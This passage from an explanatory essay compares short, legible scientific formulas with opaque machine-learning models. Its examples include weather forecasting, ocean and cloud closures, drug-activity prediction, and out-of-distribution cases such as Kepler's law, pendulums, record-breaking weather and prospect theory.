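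Beyond that, forecasters can predict only shifts in the odds, such as a higher chance of a milder week than usual. They rely on large, slow patterns like the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels eastwards around the world. ECMWF's experimental AIFS-SUBS network is roughly as accurate as the IFS from the second week to the sixth, and predicts the cloud part of that oscillation about eight days further ahead.

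A learned model can be accurate in everyday use and still misrepresent the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig gave a learned weather model starting conditions with extremely small errors. The errors should have grown very quickly at first, but in the model they didn't. This would wrongly suggest that ever better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

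### Formulas and networks for ocean eddies

Whole forecasting systems differ in resolution and data as well as method, so closures allow a cleaner comparison of methods. Researchers run a very fine simulation, average it onto a coarse grid and calculate exactly what the coarse grid misses. They can then give a formula search and a neural network the same inputs and the same target. They can test the results *offline*, against stored data, or *online*, inside a running coarse model.

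Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton did this in 2020 for ocean eddies tens of kilometres wide, which many climate models can't resolve. Their search began with a library of possible terms, built from the rates at which velocity changes from place to place, and discarded those the data didn't support. One part of the resulting formula gives the northward transport of eastward momentum by unresolved eddies:

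τ = c·(∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y)·(∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward velocities, x and y are distances in those directions, and c is a constant. The first bracket measures how fast the water spins, and the second measures how fast it stretches.

Both this formula and a neural network made a coarse, idealised ocean model more realistic, but the network was more stable and came closer to the fine simulation. Later work recovered some of the accuracy lost by using the formula. In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023), Pavel Perezhogin and colleagues put the formula into a more complete ocean model, where it produced noise at the scale of the grid. After they smoothed its output, it improved the model's average currents and energy more than the best existing closures of a similar kind did. They could also use the same value of the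 formula's scaling constant at several resolutions.

In 2023, Andrew Ross and colleagues systematically compared many closures using simulations of a simplified two-layer ocean. They averaged the simulations from a 256 × 256 grid down to 64 × 64. As *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes, they tried three ways of averaging and five definitions of the missing quantity, then tested the closures offline and online. The choice of averaging method was especially important.

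The formula search allowed derivatives as well as ordinary arithmetic. The best formula performed about as well as the neural networks under the training conditions, and better in a different type of flow. However, it applies as many as seven derivatives in a row to a measure of the water's spin. It fits on two lines, but few researchers could explain what its longest terms mean physically.

### A formula that fits well and then fails

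Karan Jakhar and colleagues found a more serious problem. In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data* (2023), they searched for closures for two-dimensional turbulence and for a fluid heated from below. The search repeatedly returned the same formula:

τ = (Δ²/12)·(∂u/∂x·∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y·∂v/∂y)

Physicists already knew this formula and can derive it in a few lines. If the velocities across a strip of width Δ are u = a·x and v = b·x, with x measured from the middle, both average zero. Their product, a·b·x², averages a·b·Δ²/12, which is exactly the missing part. For one common way of averaging, the search found a constant of Δ²/11.72 instead of Δ²/12, an error of about 2%. In a two-dimensional incompressible flow, the formula is algebraically the same as Zanna and Bolton's.

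The formula's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the true values, yet simulations that used it became unstable. In two dimensions, its terms cancel, so it neither takes energy from the averaged flow nor returns any. Disturbances then build up at the smallest scale on the grid until the simulation fails. Smagorinsky's formula usually matches the true values poorly, point by point, but simulations that use it remain stable because it always removes energy.

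A good offline fit doesn't guarantee a good closure, whether the closure is a formula or a neural network. Neural closures for two-dimensional turbulence can also become unstable, especially when trained on too little data.

Jakhar and colleagues largely solved the problem for two-dimensional turbulence in a 2025 paper, *Analytical and AI-Discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-Scale Closure for Geophysical Turbulence*. This time they judged candidate formulas by how well they reproduced the energy transfer as well as by their overall fit. The search found a longer formula that adds the next set of terms in the same derivation. Simulations using it were stable and matched the statistics of the fine simulation, including its extremes. The earlier search therefore failed because of its criterion, even though a legible formula that worked existed.

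Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026) examines a learned model of the energy in unresolved ocean eddies, which some hand-written closures need as an input.

### An equation for cloud cover

Clouds are harder to model than two-dimensional turbulence because they involve condensation, ice and rain as well as moving air. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a formula that gives the share of a grid box filled by clouds. They took data from global simulations fine enough to represent individual storms and averaged it onto a coarse grid. They also required the formula to obey physical rules, such as that cloud cover must not fall as humidity rises.

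The best formula had an R² of 0.94, close to that of neural networks with thousands of parameters. It was also more accurate than a widely used older scheme in every type of cloud they examined. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025) gives a version with ten adjustable numbers, retuned inside the German climate model ICON. At a temperature of −16°C, and where humidity doesn't change with height, it simplifies to:

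cloud cover = 0.118 + 1.234h + 2.83h² − 1/(w/1.47 + i/0.344 + 0.615)

Here h is the relative humidity minus 0.6025, and w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and ice per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. At 90% humidity with 14.7 milligrams of water and no ice, clouds fill 64% of the box. With a tenth as much water, they fill 12%.

We can read several facts about clouds from the formula. A milligram of ice counts for about four times as much as a milligram of water. Air that is 10°C warmer at the same relative humidity has about 25 percentage points less cloud. Another term adds cloud where humidity falls quickly with height, as it does at the top of the low cloud sheets over parts of the subtropical oceans. A fall of 50 percentage points per kilometre adds about 15 points of cloud.

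The retuned formula reduced some long-standing errors in ICON's cloud cover and in its balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. This is stronger evidence than the R², because the formula had to work with the rest of a climate model. But it replaces only one of the model's closures, and cloud cover may be easier to summarise with a formula than rainfall or the rising air in a thunderstorm.

### NeuralGCM

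NeuralGCM, described in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023), keeps the fluid equations but replaces nearly all the closures with a neural network. At each time step, a conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of air, heat and moisture. The network then processes each vertical column of the atmosphere separately, estimating the effect of everything the solver leaves out, including clouds, radiation and small eddies.

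The researchers trained the network while it was connected to the solver. They ran the whole model forward, at first for six simulated hours and eventually for five days, compared the result with ERA5 and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. The network therefore learned from the effects of its own mistakes on later steps, which offline fitting does not account for.

| Model | What it calculates with | Grid | Accuracy |
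|---|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble (ENS) | Equations and hand-written closures | 9 km since 2023 | The physical standard |
| NeuralGCM ensemble | Equations and a learned closure | About 140 km | As good as ENS or better on most measures, up to 15 days |
| GenCast | A network only | About 28 km | Better than ENS on 97.4% of combinations |

A version of NeuralGCM that makes single forecasts was about as accurate as GraphCast for the first few days, and its later forecasts were sharper. Its winds were also more realistically balanced with the pressure pattern. Price and colleagues object that NeuralGCM's ensemble has a far coarser grid than the forecasts that weather services issue and would be difficult to scale up. On present evidence, a model can keep the equations with little or no loss of accuracy at coarse resolution, but nobody has shown the same at the resolution of GenCast or the IFS.

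The equations also make it possible to simulate decades of climate when researchers supply the sea temperatures, but not reliably. In one test, 22 of 37 simulations ran for 40 years without breaking down.

A conventional climate model has separate closures for radiation, rain and turbulence, so a scientist can see how much each one warms the air. NeuralGCM's network gives only the total, which makes it less legible in this respect. Researchers could in principle train the constants of short formulas through the solver, as they did the network, so we can't tell from NeuralGCM's accuracy how much accuracy they would lose by using readable closures instead.

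## Drug activity: from the Hansch equation to deep learning

Chemists looking for a drug usually start with a molecule that has some of the effect they want, then make and test hundreds of variations on it. To help choose which variations to make first, they use models that predict a molecule's activity from its structure, called *quantitative structure–activity relationships* (QSARs). Over sixty years, these models have grown from one-line formulas to networks with tens of millions of weights.

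The formulas began with plant hormones. In 1946, Corwin Hansch, a chemist at Pomona College in California, and the botanist Robert Muir started to compare the structures of synthetic hormones with their effects. Hansch recalls in *A Quantitative Approach to Biochemical Structure-Activity Relationships* (1969) that they soon had interesting qualitative results. An equation took much longer. Hansch and Toshio Fujita published its general form in 1964:

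log(1/C) = −aπ² + bπ + ρσ + c

Here C is the concentration that produces a chosen effect. A more potent drug produces the effect at a lower concentration, so log(1/C) rises with potency, and an increase of 1 means a tenfold increase in potency.

π and σ describe a *substituent*, an atom or group that replaces a hydrogen atom. π is the change it makes to how oily the molecule is:

π = log P (with the substituent) − log P (with hydrogen)

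P is the molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, divided by its concentration in water, once it has spread between the two. In the medicinal chemist Hugo Kubinyi's lecture notes, chlorine on a benzene ring has a π of about 0.7, so it raises P about fivefold. An OH group has a π of about −0.6, so it reduces P to about a quarter. σ measures how strongly the substituent pulls electrons away from the ring. The chemist fits a, b, ρ and c to measurements.

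The equation has a squared term because a drug has to pass through both water and fatty membranes. A molecule that is too water-soluble can't enter a membrane, and one that is too fat-soluble gets stuck there. Potency peaks where the slope, −2aπ + b, is zero, so the best value is π = b/2a.

Patrick, in the textbook *An Introduction to Medicinal Chemistry*, gives an equation for ethers that act as anaesthetics. It uses the whole molecule's log P instead of π and has no σ term:

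log(1/C) = −0.22(log P)² + 1.04·log P + 2.16

The best log P is 1.04/(2 × 0.22), or 2.36, at which an ether is about 230 times as concentrated in octanol as in water. The equation predicts that an ether with a log P of 0, which dissolves equally well in both, would need about 17 times the concentration to have the same effect.

### What a chemist learns from the signs

Kubinyi also lists the potencies of 22 molecules that block adrenaline. They share a core and differ only in what is attached at two positions on a benzene ring. Fitting them gives approximately:

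log(1/C) = 1.15π − 1.46σ⁺ + 7.82

σ⁺ is a version of σ for cases where a positive charge develops next to the ring. These substituents aren't oily enough to pass the peak, so the fit leaves out π². The table compares the formula with the measurements for some of the molecules. "Far" is the position opposite the rest of the molecule, and "side" is the one next to it.

| Substituent | π | σ⁺ | Formula | Measured |
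|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.82 | 7.46 |
| Methyl, far | 0.52 | −0.31 | 8.87 | 9.30 |
| Bromine, far | 1.02 | 0.15 | 8.77 | 8.89 |
| Methyl, side | 0.51 | −0.07 | 8.51 | 8.46 |
| Bromine, side | 0.94 | 0.41 | 8.30 | 8.30 |

The methyl versions are more potent than the bromine versions, even though bromine makes the molecule oilier. The coefficient of π is positive, so oilier substituents increase potency. The coefficient of σ⁺ is negative, so substituents that push electrons into the ring also increase potency. Methyl has both properties. A chemist might therefore try an ethyl group, which is oilier than methyl and pushes electrons about as strongly. With π at 1.0 and σ⁺ at −0.3, the formula predicts a potency of 9.4, higher than any in the table. The negative coefficient also suggests that a positive charge forms near the ring when the drug acts, which chemists can test separately.

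The formula works only for this family of molecules. The constant 7.82 includes the effect of everything the 22 molecules have in common, including how their shared core fits the target. A molecule with a different core may bind differently, so the constant and coefficients don't carry over to it. The formula also has no term for size, so it would fail for a substituent too bulky to fit.

Equations fitted to small families of molecules are also fragile. Kubinyi describes a 1962 attempt to predict the toxicity of 14 benzoic acids to mosquito larvae from σ alone. The correlation was 0.71 for all 14 acids and 0.92 after one was removed.

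### Forests and the Merck challenge

Drug companies also wanted predictions for molecules with many different cores. They replaced π and σ with thousands of *descriptors*, most of which count small structural patterns. One type records two atoms and the number of bonds between them, such as a nitrogen four bonds from an oxygen. From 2003, the usual way to turn descriptors into a prediction was a random forest, the method Breiman preferred.

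A random forest can handle any molecule a chemist can draw, and nobody has to look up constants first. But it has no coefficients whose signs a chemist can read. The same pattern may raise the prediction in one tree and lower it in another, depending on what else the molecule contains.

In 2012, the drug company Merck sponsored a competition to beat its random forests on 15 datasets of about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules each. Contestants trained their models on the 75% of molecules that Merck had tested first and predicted the 25% it had tested later. Merck disguised the names of the descriptors, so contestants could not apply knowledge of chemistry. The winning entry, which combined deep networks with other methods, raised the mean R² (here the squared correlation between predictions and measurements) from 0.42 to 0.49.

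Ma, Sheridan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, then tested deep networks on their own, with one set of design choices for every dataset. The networks beat the forests on 13 of the 15 datasets, and on 13 of 15 others that the researchers hadn't used to make those choices. These are some of the R² values:

| Property | Random forest | Deep network |
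|---|---|---|
| Oiliness | 0.685 | 0.822 |
| Binding to proteins in blood | 0.420 | 0.598 |
| Blocking thrombin (blood clotting) | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Blocking HIV protease | 0.530 | 0.543 |
| Blocking DPP4 (a diabetes target) | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| Mean of the 15 competition datasets | 0.423 | 0.496 |
| Mean of the 15 other datasets | 0.361 | 0.411 |

The random forests reached about 85% of the neural networks' mean R² on the competition data. This gap doesn't measure how much accuracy a legible theory gives up, because both methods are opaque. Nobody could have entered a Hansch equation for 50,000 molecules with unrelated cores. The networks also had to be large to beat the forests, since one with a single layer of 12 neurons only matched them.

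Much of the information in the descriptors still concerns the two properties that Hansch used. *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning*, a post on Blopig, an Oxford research group's blog, describes a model that predicts solubility and three other properties from 48 descriptors, with a mean R² of 0.42. With only two descriptors, one for how oily each part of the molecule's surface is and one for its electric charge, R² was still 0.36. However, each of the two is a list of several numbers, and the model combined them using a large set of decision trees, so this is not a legible theory.

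Chemists can often accept an opaque model because they use it to decide what to test and then run the test anyway. Ma and colleagues say that even an R² of about 0.3 can be useful for this. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, similarly says in People's Daily Online's *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (2026) that regulators require evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but not a complete explanation of how it works.

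### Graph networks and pretrained models

A *graph network* learns its own features from a molecule's atoms and bonds, so it doesn't need a list of descriptors. It starts with a few numbers for each atom, such as its element and charge, and combines them with the numbers of the atoms bonded to it. After several rounds, each atom's numbers reflect its whole neighbourhood. The network then adds up the numbers from all the atoms and predicts the property from the total. Feinberg, Sheridan and colleagues (2019) reported large gains from this approach in predicting ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity) in *Step Change Improvement in ADMET Prediction with PotentialNet Deep Featurization*. A chemist can at least name the inputs to a forest, but not the features that a graph network learns.

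Most drug projects have too few measurements to train such a network well, so researchers first *pretrain* it on more plentiful data. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) presents CheMeleon, a network that learns to calculate ordinary molecular descriptors before researchers adapt it to predict a particular property.

More elaborate models haven't reliably performed better. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) compared many methods on 58 tasks. The best was TabPFN, a general-purpose network for tabular data, using standard descriptors. Its average rank was 5.43, compared with 10.25 for CheMeleon.

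*Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) counted which type of model came first on 26 properties, using two measures of accuracy and three ways of choosing the test molecules:

| Test molecules | Classical models | Graph networks | Models that read molecules as text | Rules from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 38 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| With different cores | 25 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
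| With different structures overall | 11 | 19 | 21 | 1 |

Classical models, such as forests, won most often when the test molecules resembled the training data, and much less often when they didn't. The rules from a language model, the closest thing in the table to a legible theory, won only 3 of 156 comparisons, though that count doesn't show how far behind they were.

### Activity cliffs

All these methods rely on similar molecules behaving similarly. An *activity cliff* is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potencies. According to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, replacing a single atom can change a molecule's binding strength a thousandfold. For instance, the new atom might collide with the wall of the target's pocket.

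van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 methods on molecules that act on 30 biological targets. Every method did worse on molecules involved in cliffs, and methods that used descriptors did better than more complex deep networks. A software error had mislabelled some of the pairs. When van Tilborg and colleagues corrected it in 2023 and retrained the models, their conclusions didn't change. Cliffs aren't rare, either. In the corrected data, they involve 25% of the molecules for the androgen receptor and 48% of those for a blood-clotting protein called factor X.

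Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness. Janela and Bajorath (2023), in *Rationalizing general limitations in assessing and comparing methods for compound potency prediction*, found that molecules of intermediate potency largely determine the scores, and that all the methods predict those well. *Large-Scale Predictions of Compound Potency with Original and Modified Activity Classes* reports that a very simple rule, copying the potency of the most similar training molecule, did about as well as deep networks, even though that rule fails at cliffs by design.

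A chemist who has a structure of the drug bound to its target can often explain an activity cliff afterwards. So a cliff may have a legible mechanism even when no short formula in π and σ would have predicted it.

### Blind challenges

Drug researchers also hold blind challenges like CASP, in which contestants predict unpublished answers. The benchmarking platform Polaris ran one in early 2025 with the open-science project OpenADMET and the ASAP Discovery consortium, which was developing antiviral drugs. MacDermott-Opeskin, Scheen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Computational Community Blind Challenge on Pan-Coronavirus Drug Discovery Data*. Contestants predicted how strongly molecules block an enzyme in two coronaviruses, as well as five ADMET properties.

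The ADMET part had 39 entries. *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025) describes the runner-up, a graph network trained only on public data. The winning model also used private data. *Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge* describes the third-placed entry, which used descriptors and TabPFN. Solubility and the rate at which the liver clears a drug were especially hard to predict, according to Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery*.

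The next challenge, ExpansionRx, ran into early 2026 and attracted about 370 groups. It used more than 7,000 molecules from a real drug programme, and contestants again had to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. The company Inductive Bio won with a combination of several graph networks, which it first trained on data pooled from many sources and then adapted to this programme. Merck came second, also with graph networks.

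The fourth-placed team, deepmirror, chose a method for each property separately. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports what worked best:

| Property | Best method for deepmirror |
|---|---|
| Oiliness and solubility | Graph networks that learn several properties at once, with outside data |
| Clearance by the liver | Decision trees as good as graph networks or better, with predicted oiliness as an extra input |
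| Passage through a layer of cells | Decision trees as good as graph networks or better |
| Binding to proteins in mouse blood | Two kinds of graph network combined, without outside data |

More data didn't always help. Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports that when Merck added about 700,000 of its own molecules to the roughly 2,000 from the programme, its predictions of solubility improved but its predictions of oiliness got worse. Merck's models had an R² for oiliness of about 0.9 on its own later molecules but only about 0.75 in the challenge, probably in part because the two laboratories measured oiliness differently.

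Knowing how a laboratory took its measurements could matter as much as the choice of model. Inductive Bio noticed an odd cluster of solubility values near 50–100 micromolar among the earliest molecules. It suspected that the laboratory had tested those molecules only up to about 100 micromolar, and later ones up to 300, and that many of the clustered values therefore reflected the test's upper limit rather than the molecules' actual solubility. Replacing those values with 250 micromolar reduced the error on the final test.

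OpenADMET's third challenge, in 2026, concerned PXR, a protein that makes the liver break down drugs faster when a drug activates it. More than 350 groups took part, according to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026). With so many entries, some of the best may differ only by luck. OpenADMET's *Peak Performance or Just Noise?* (2026) discusses this problem.

### Noise in the measurements

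If a laboratory measures the same molecule's potency twice, the results typically differ by a few tenths of a log unit. Results from different laboratories often differ by more. These random errors put a ceiling on any model's R²:

highest possible R² = V/(V + E)

V is the variance of the molecules' true potencies and E is the variance of the measurement errors. The table gives the ceiling for some plausible values, with spreads and errors as standard deviations in log units:

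| True spread of potencies | Error of 0.3 | Error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The ceiling is lower when the molecules have similar potencies, as they often do late in a project, when chemists make only small changes to a good drug.

Noise also changes how much accuracy a simple model appears to lose. Suppose a formula accounts for 50% of the true variation and a network for 75%. With perfect measurements, their R² values would be 0.50 and 0.75. With a noise ceiling of 0.59, they would be about 0.30 and 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. Someone who forgot the ceiling would also conclude that the formula misses 70% of the predictable variation, when it misses half. A completeness score avoids this mistake only if the researchers know how noisy the measurements are.

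For the adrenaline blockers, the formula's typical error is about 0.2 log units, roughly as much as repeated measurements in a good laboratory would vary. That figure somewhat understates the error to expect on new molecules, because the formula's three constants were fitted to the same 22 molecules. Even so, a network could do little better within that family. Across thousands of molecules with unrelated cores, Merck's forests and networks both fell far below the ceilings in the table, so noise alone probably doesn't explain their errors.

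## Predicting outside the range of the data

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on cases similar to those used to fit them. People who favour short laws often accept that a network may predict better on such cases, but expect a law to make up for this on cases that are *out-of-distribution*, meaning outside the range or kind of data used for fitting. For example, a heatwave may be hotter than any on record, a chemist may want to know the properties of a kind of material nobody has measured, or a government may introduce a new tax and so change the system that produced the data. A model can predict well in one of these situations and badly in another.

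### From Saturn to Neptune

In 1619 astronomers knew of six planets, and Saturn was the farthest from the Sun. Neptune, discovered in 1846, is about three times as far out. If we measure periods in years and distances in multiples of the Earth's, the constant in Kepler's third law is 1. Neptune's distance of 30.07 then gives a period of √(30.07³), or 165 years, which is correct.

The law has only one adjustable number, so data from six planets are more than enough to determine it. A polynomial with six coefficients can also match the law's values for those planets exactly, but it predicts a period of about minus 11,000 years for Neptune.

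A formula with few adjustable numbers can still predict badly outside the range of its data. A straight line through Jupiter and Saturn has only two, and it gives Neptune a period of 113 years. Kepler's law also works because the Sun's gravity holds both Saturn and Neptune in orbit, and the form of the law reflects how that force changes with distance.

A wrong formula can also extrapolate worse than an opaque model whose predictions stay within the range of its training data. A random forest averages outcomes from that data, so it could never predict a period longer than Saturn's 29 years. That is far too short for Neptune, but much closer than the polynomial's minus 11,000 years.

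### A pendulum that swings too far

Even a good formula has limits. Physics students learn that the period of a pendulum is:

T = 2π√(L/g)

L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula leaves out the amplitude, the largest angle the pendulum reaches from the vertical, because its derivation replaces sin θ with θ in radians. Sin θ determines how hard gravity pulls the pendulum back at angle θ. At 20° the two are almost equal, at 0.342 and 0.349. At 90° they are 1 and 1.57, so the approximation greatly overestimates the pull and the formula gives too short a period.

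The table gives periods in seconds for a one-metre pendulum on a rigid rod. The last column is the formula's result multiplied by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is now the amplitude.

| Amplitude | True period | Formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.02 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| 45° | 2.09 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| 90° | 2.37 | 2.01 | 2.32 |
| 150° | 3.54 | 2.01 | 2.87 |

At 90°, the true period is 18% longer than the formula's. Someone who had only timed swings of up to 20° would have had little reason to expect this, because the period changes by less than 1% over that range. A network trained on the same swings would probably do no better.

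However, a physicist can see that the derivation fails for large swings because it replaces sin θ with θ, and can work out the correction without timing any. The original equation, which keeps sin θ, is just as short and holds at every amplitude if there is no friction. So a legible theory can be useful even where its predictions are wrong, because people can work out where it stops being accurate.

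### Record-breaking weather

The largest test of prediction outside the observed range comes from weather forecasting. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES, ECMWF's physical forecast, with GraphCast and two similar networks, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They counted a value in 2020 as a record if it was more extreme than every value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

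Over the whole year, the networks were mostly more accurate than HRES. But on record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, and the same was true in 2018. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. HRES's errors grew much less.

HRES solves equations of motion that still hold on a record-breaking day, which may explain the difference. But HRES is a huge simulation that nobody can follow as a whole, so the difference supports building known equations into a model, not using short formulas.

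Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. Training for the lowest squared error favours averaged forecasts, whereas HRES describes one outcome that could happen. In the earlier example of a storm that will hit one of two towns, the averaged forecast never predicts hurricane-force winds, although one town is certain to get them. This explains why the networks forecast too few records.

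Averaging doesn't fully explain the networks' larger errors on records. Even in the town that the storm hits, the averaged forecast has half the expected squared error of a forecast that picks a town at random. If HRES differed from the networks only by forecasting a single outcome, it should have done worse than they did on records too. It probably had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or its equations.

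Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing whole sets of forecasts. They tested operational versions of GenCast and FGN against ECMWF's physical ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Their main measure for records was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). The first results column shows how much each system improved on the physical ensemble's score three days ahead. The second shows the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the set, at lead times of up to five days.

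| Forecasts | Improvement in Brier score | Records missed by every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physical ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction is a short formula that uses past errors to adjust the average and spread of the forecasts at each place. It greatly reduced the number of missed records, so many of the physical ensemble's misses came from ordinary bias, which has little to do with extrapolation. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and the networks still had better Brier scores.

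The ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which contained about 796,000 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and only 317,000 were in both. When judged against ERA5, the physical ensemble predicted records better than the networks at some lead times. When judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the networks again did better, by 7–19%. The study covers only one year and one variable. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing ensembles too.

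Predicting a local record may also be closer to interpolation than extrapolation if the model was trained on data from the whole globe. London's high of about 40°C in July 2022 was a record there but not unusual for Seville, and global training data include many days that hot. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

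Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, forced FourCastNet, another learned weather model, to extrapolate by removing the strongest storms from its training data. They cut every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept.

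They then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa. The comparison copies predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong storms barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the storm was already strong, they predicted it would weaken. Their forecasts of storm tracks and everyday weather were about as good as the comparison copies', so ordinary accuracy scores would not have shown this failure.

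Meteorologists have a short rule that does extend to stronger storms. Above the lowest layer of air, the pull of low pressure towards the centre roughly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 50 km from the centre and a latitude of 20°, a wind of 70 metres per second requires the surface to slope nearly twice as steeply as a wind of 50 metres per second does. Anyone can do the same calculation for a storm stronger than any in history.

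Even after training on the full data, FourCastNet produced forecasts that broke this rule within about 200 km of a storm's centre. A network can evidently make useful forecasts of familiar kinds of storm even when those forecasts break the rule. The rule doesn't predict whether a storm will strengthen, so it can't replace the network.

FourCastNet did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data for only one ocean. It then predicted many Category 5 storms in that ocean, and for three of 13 in the western Pacific it did about as well as with the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics, which were in all the training sets, didn't help in the same way. They can have equally low pressure, but they get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical storms get theirs from condensing water vapour. The network could apply what it had learned to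 a new place, but only if the mechanism was the same.

Newer models have improved unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN predicted storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physical ensemble's average error was less than 10%. A storm's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which needn't be unusual even when the storm is. Unusual tracks may be harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

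### New materials and new gambles

A new material may have ordinary values and still be unlike anything in the training data. Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, tested this kind of extrapolation on nine datasets. Six covered materials and molecules, including the melting points of compounds and the strength of concrete. The other three covered fish, abalone and aircraft wing noise.

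The researchers' program built 500,000 candidate formulas for each test by raising two to five inputs to various powers, or taking their logarithms, and multiplying the results. It kept the one most closely correlated with the outcome and fitted a straight line to it. One formula for the strength of concrete was:

√cement × age^¼ / (√fine aggregate × water^1.5)

An engineer can see at once that extra water weakens the concrete. Muckley and colleagues compared these formulas with random forests and small neural networks that used all the original inputs. They tested the models on randomly chosen data, and also on whole clusters of similar items left out of training. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is about what you would get by always guessing the average.

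| Test items | Error of formulas | Error of opaque models | Tests in which opaque models did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.67 | 0.33 | 87% |
| From new clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 60% |

If we treat the opaque models as the best achievable, the formulas' completeness rises from (1 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.49, to (1 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.77), or 0.83. It rises even though the formulas' errors grew, because the opaque models lost most of their advantage. Both kinds of model ended up little better than guessing the average.

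The test also slightly favoured the formulas, because the program chose each one by checking it against a further cluster that the forests and networks didn't train on, and because the researchers left the opaque models on their default settings. The formulas did best on the weight of fish and the heat capacity of molecules, where they beat the opaque models on new clusters almost every time. The best formula accounted for more than 85% of the variation in each of those datasets, but only 39% for the band gaps of crystals. This suggests that a formula extrapolates well when it captures most of what matters, and that being short isn't enough.

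Economics provides a clearer case of a theory earning back its cost. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected data on 44 groups of people who had said what sure sum of money they considered as good as a given gamble. *Cumulative prospect theory* predicts these sums with four adjustable numbers. Two of them describe how people weigh a probability p:

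w(p) = δ·p^γ / (δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Suppose δ is 1 and γ is 0.5, and that people value money in proportion to its amount. A 10% chance then gets a weight of 0.25, so a 10% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is worth $25. The theory gives $250 for the same chance of $1,000. A random forest trained only on prizes of up to $100 could never predict more than $100 or so.

Within a single group, the theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the second group directly. The forest often transferred well, but its worst errors were much larger than the theory's. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, the ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for the theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest.

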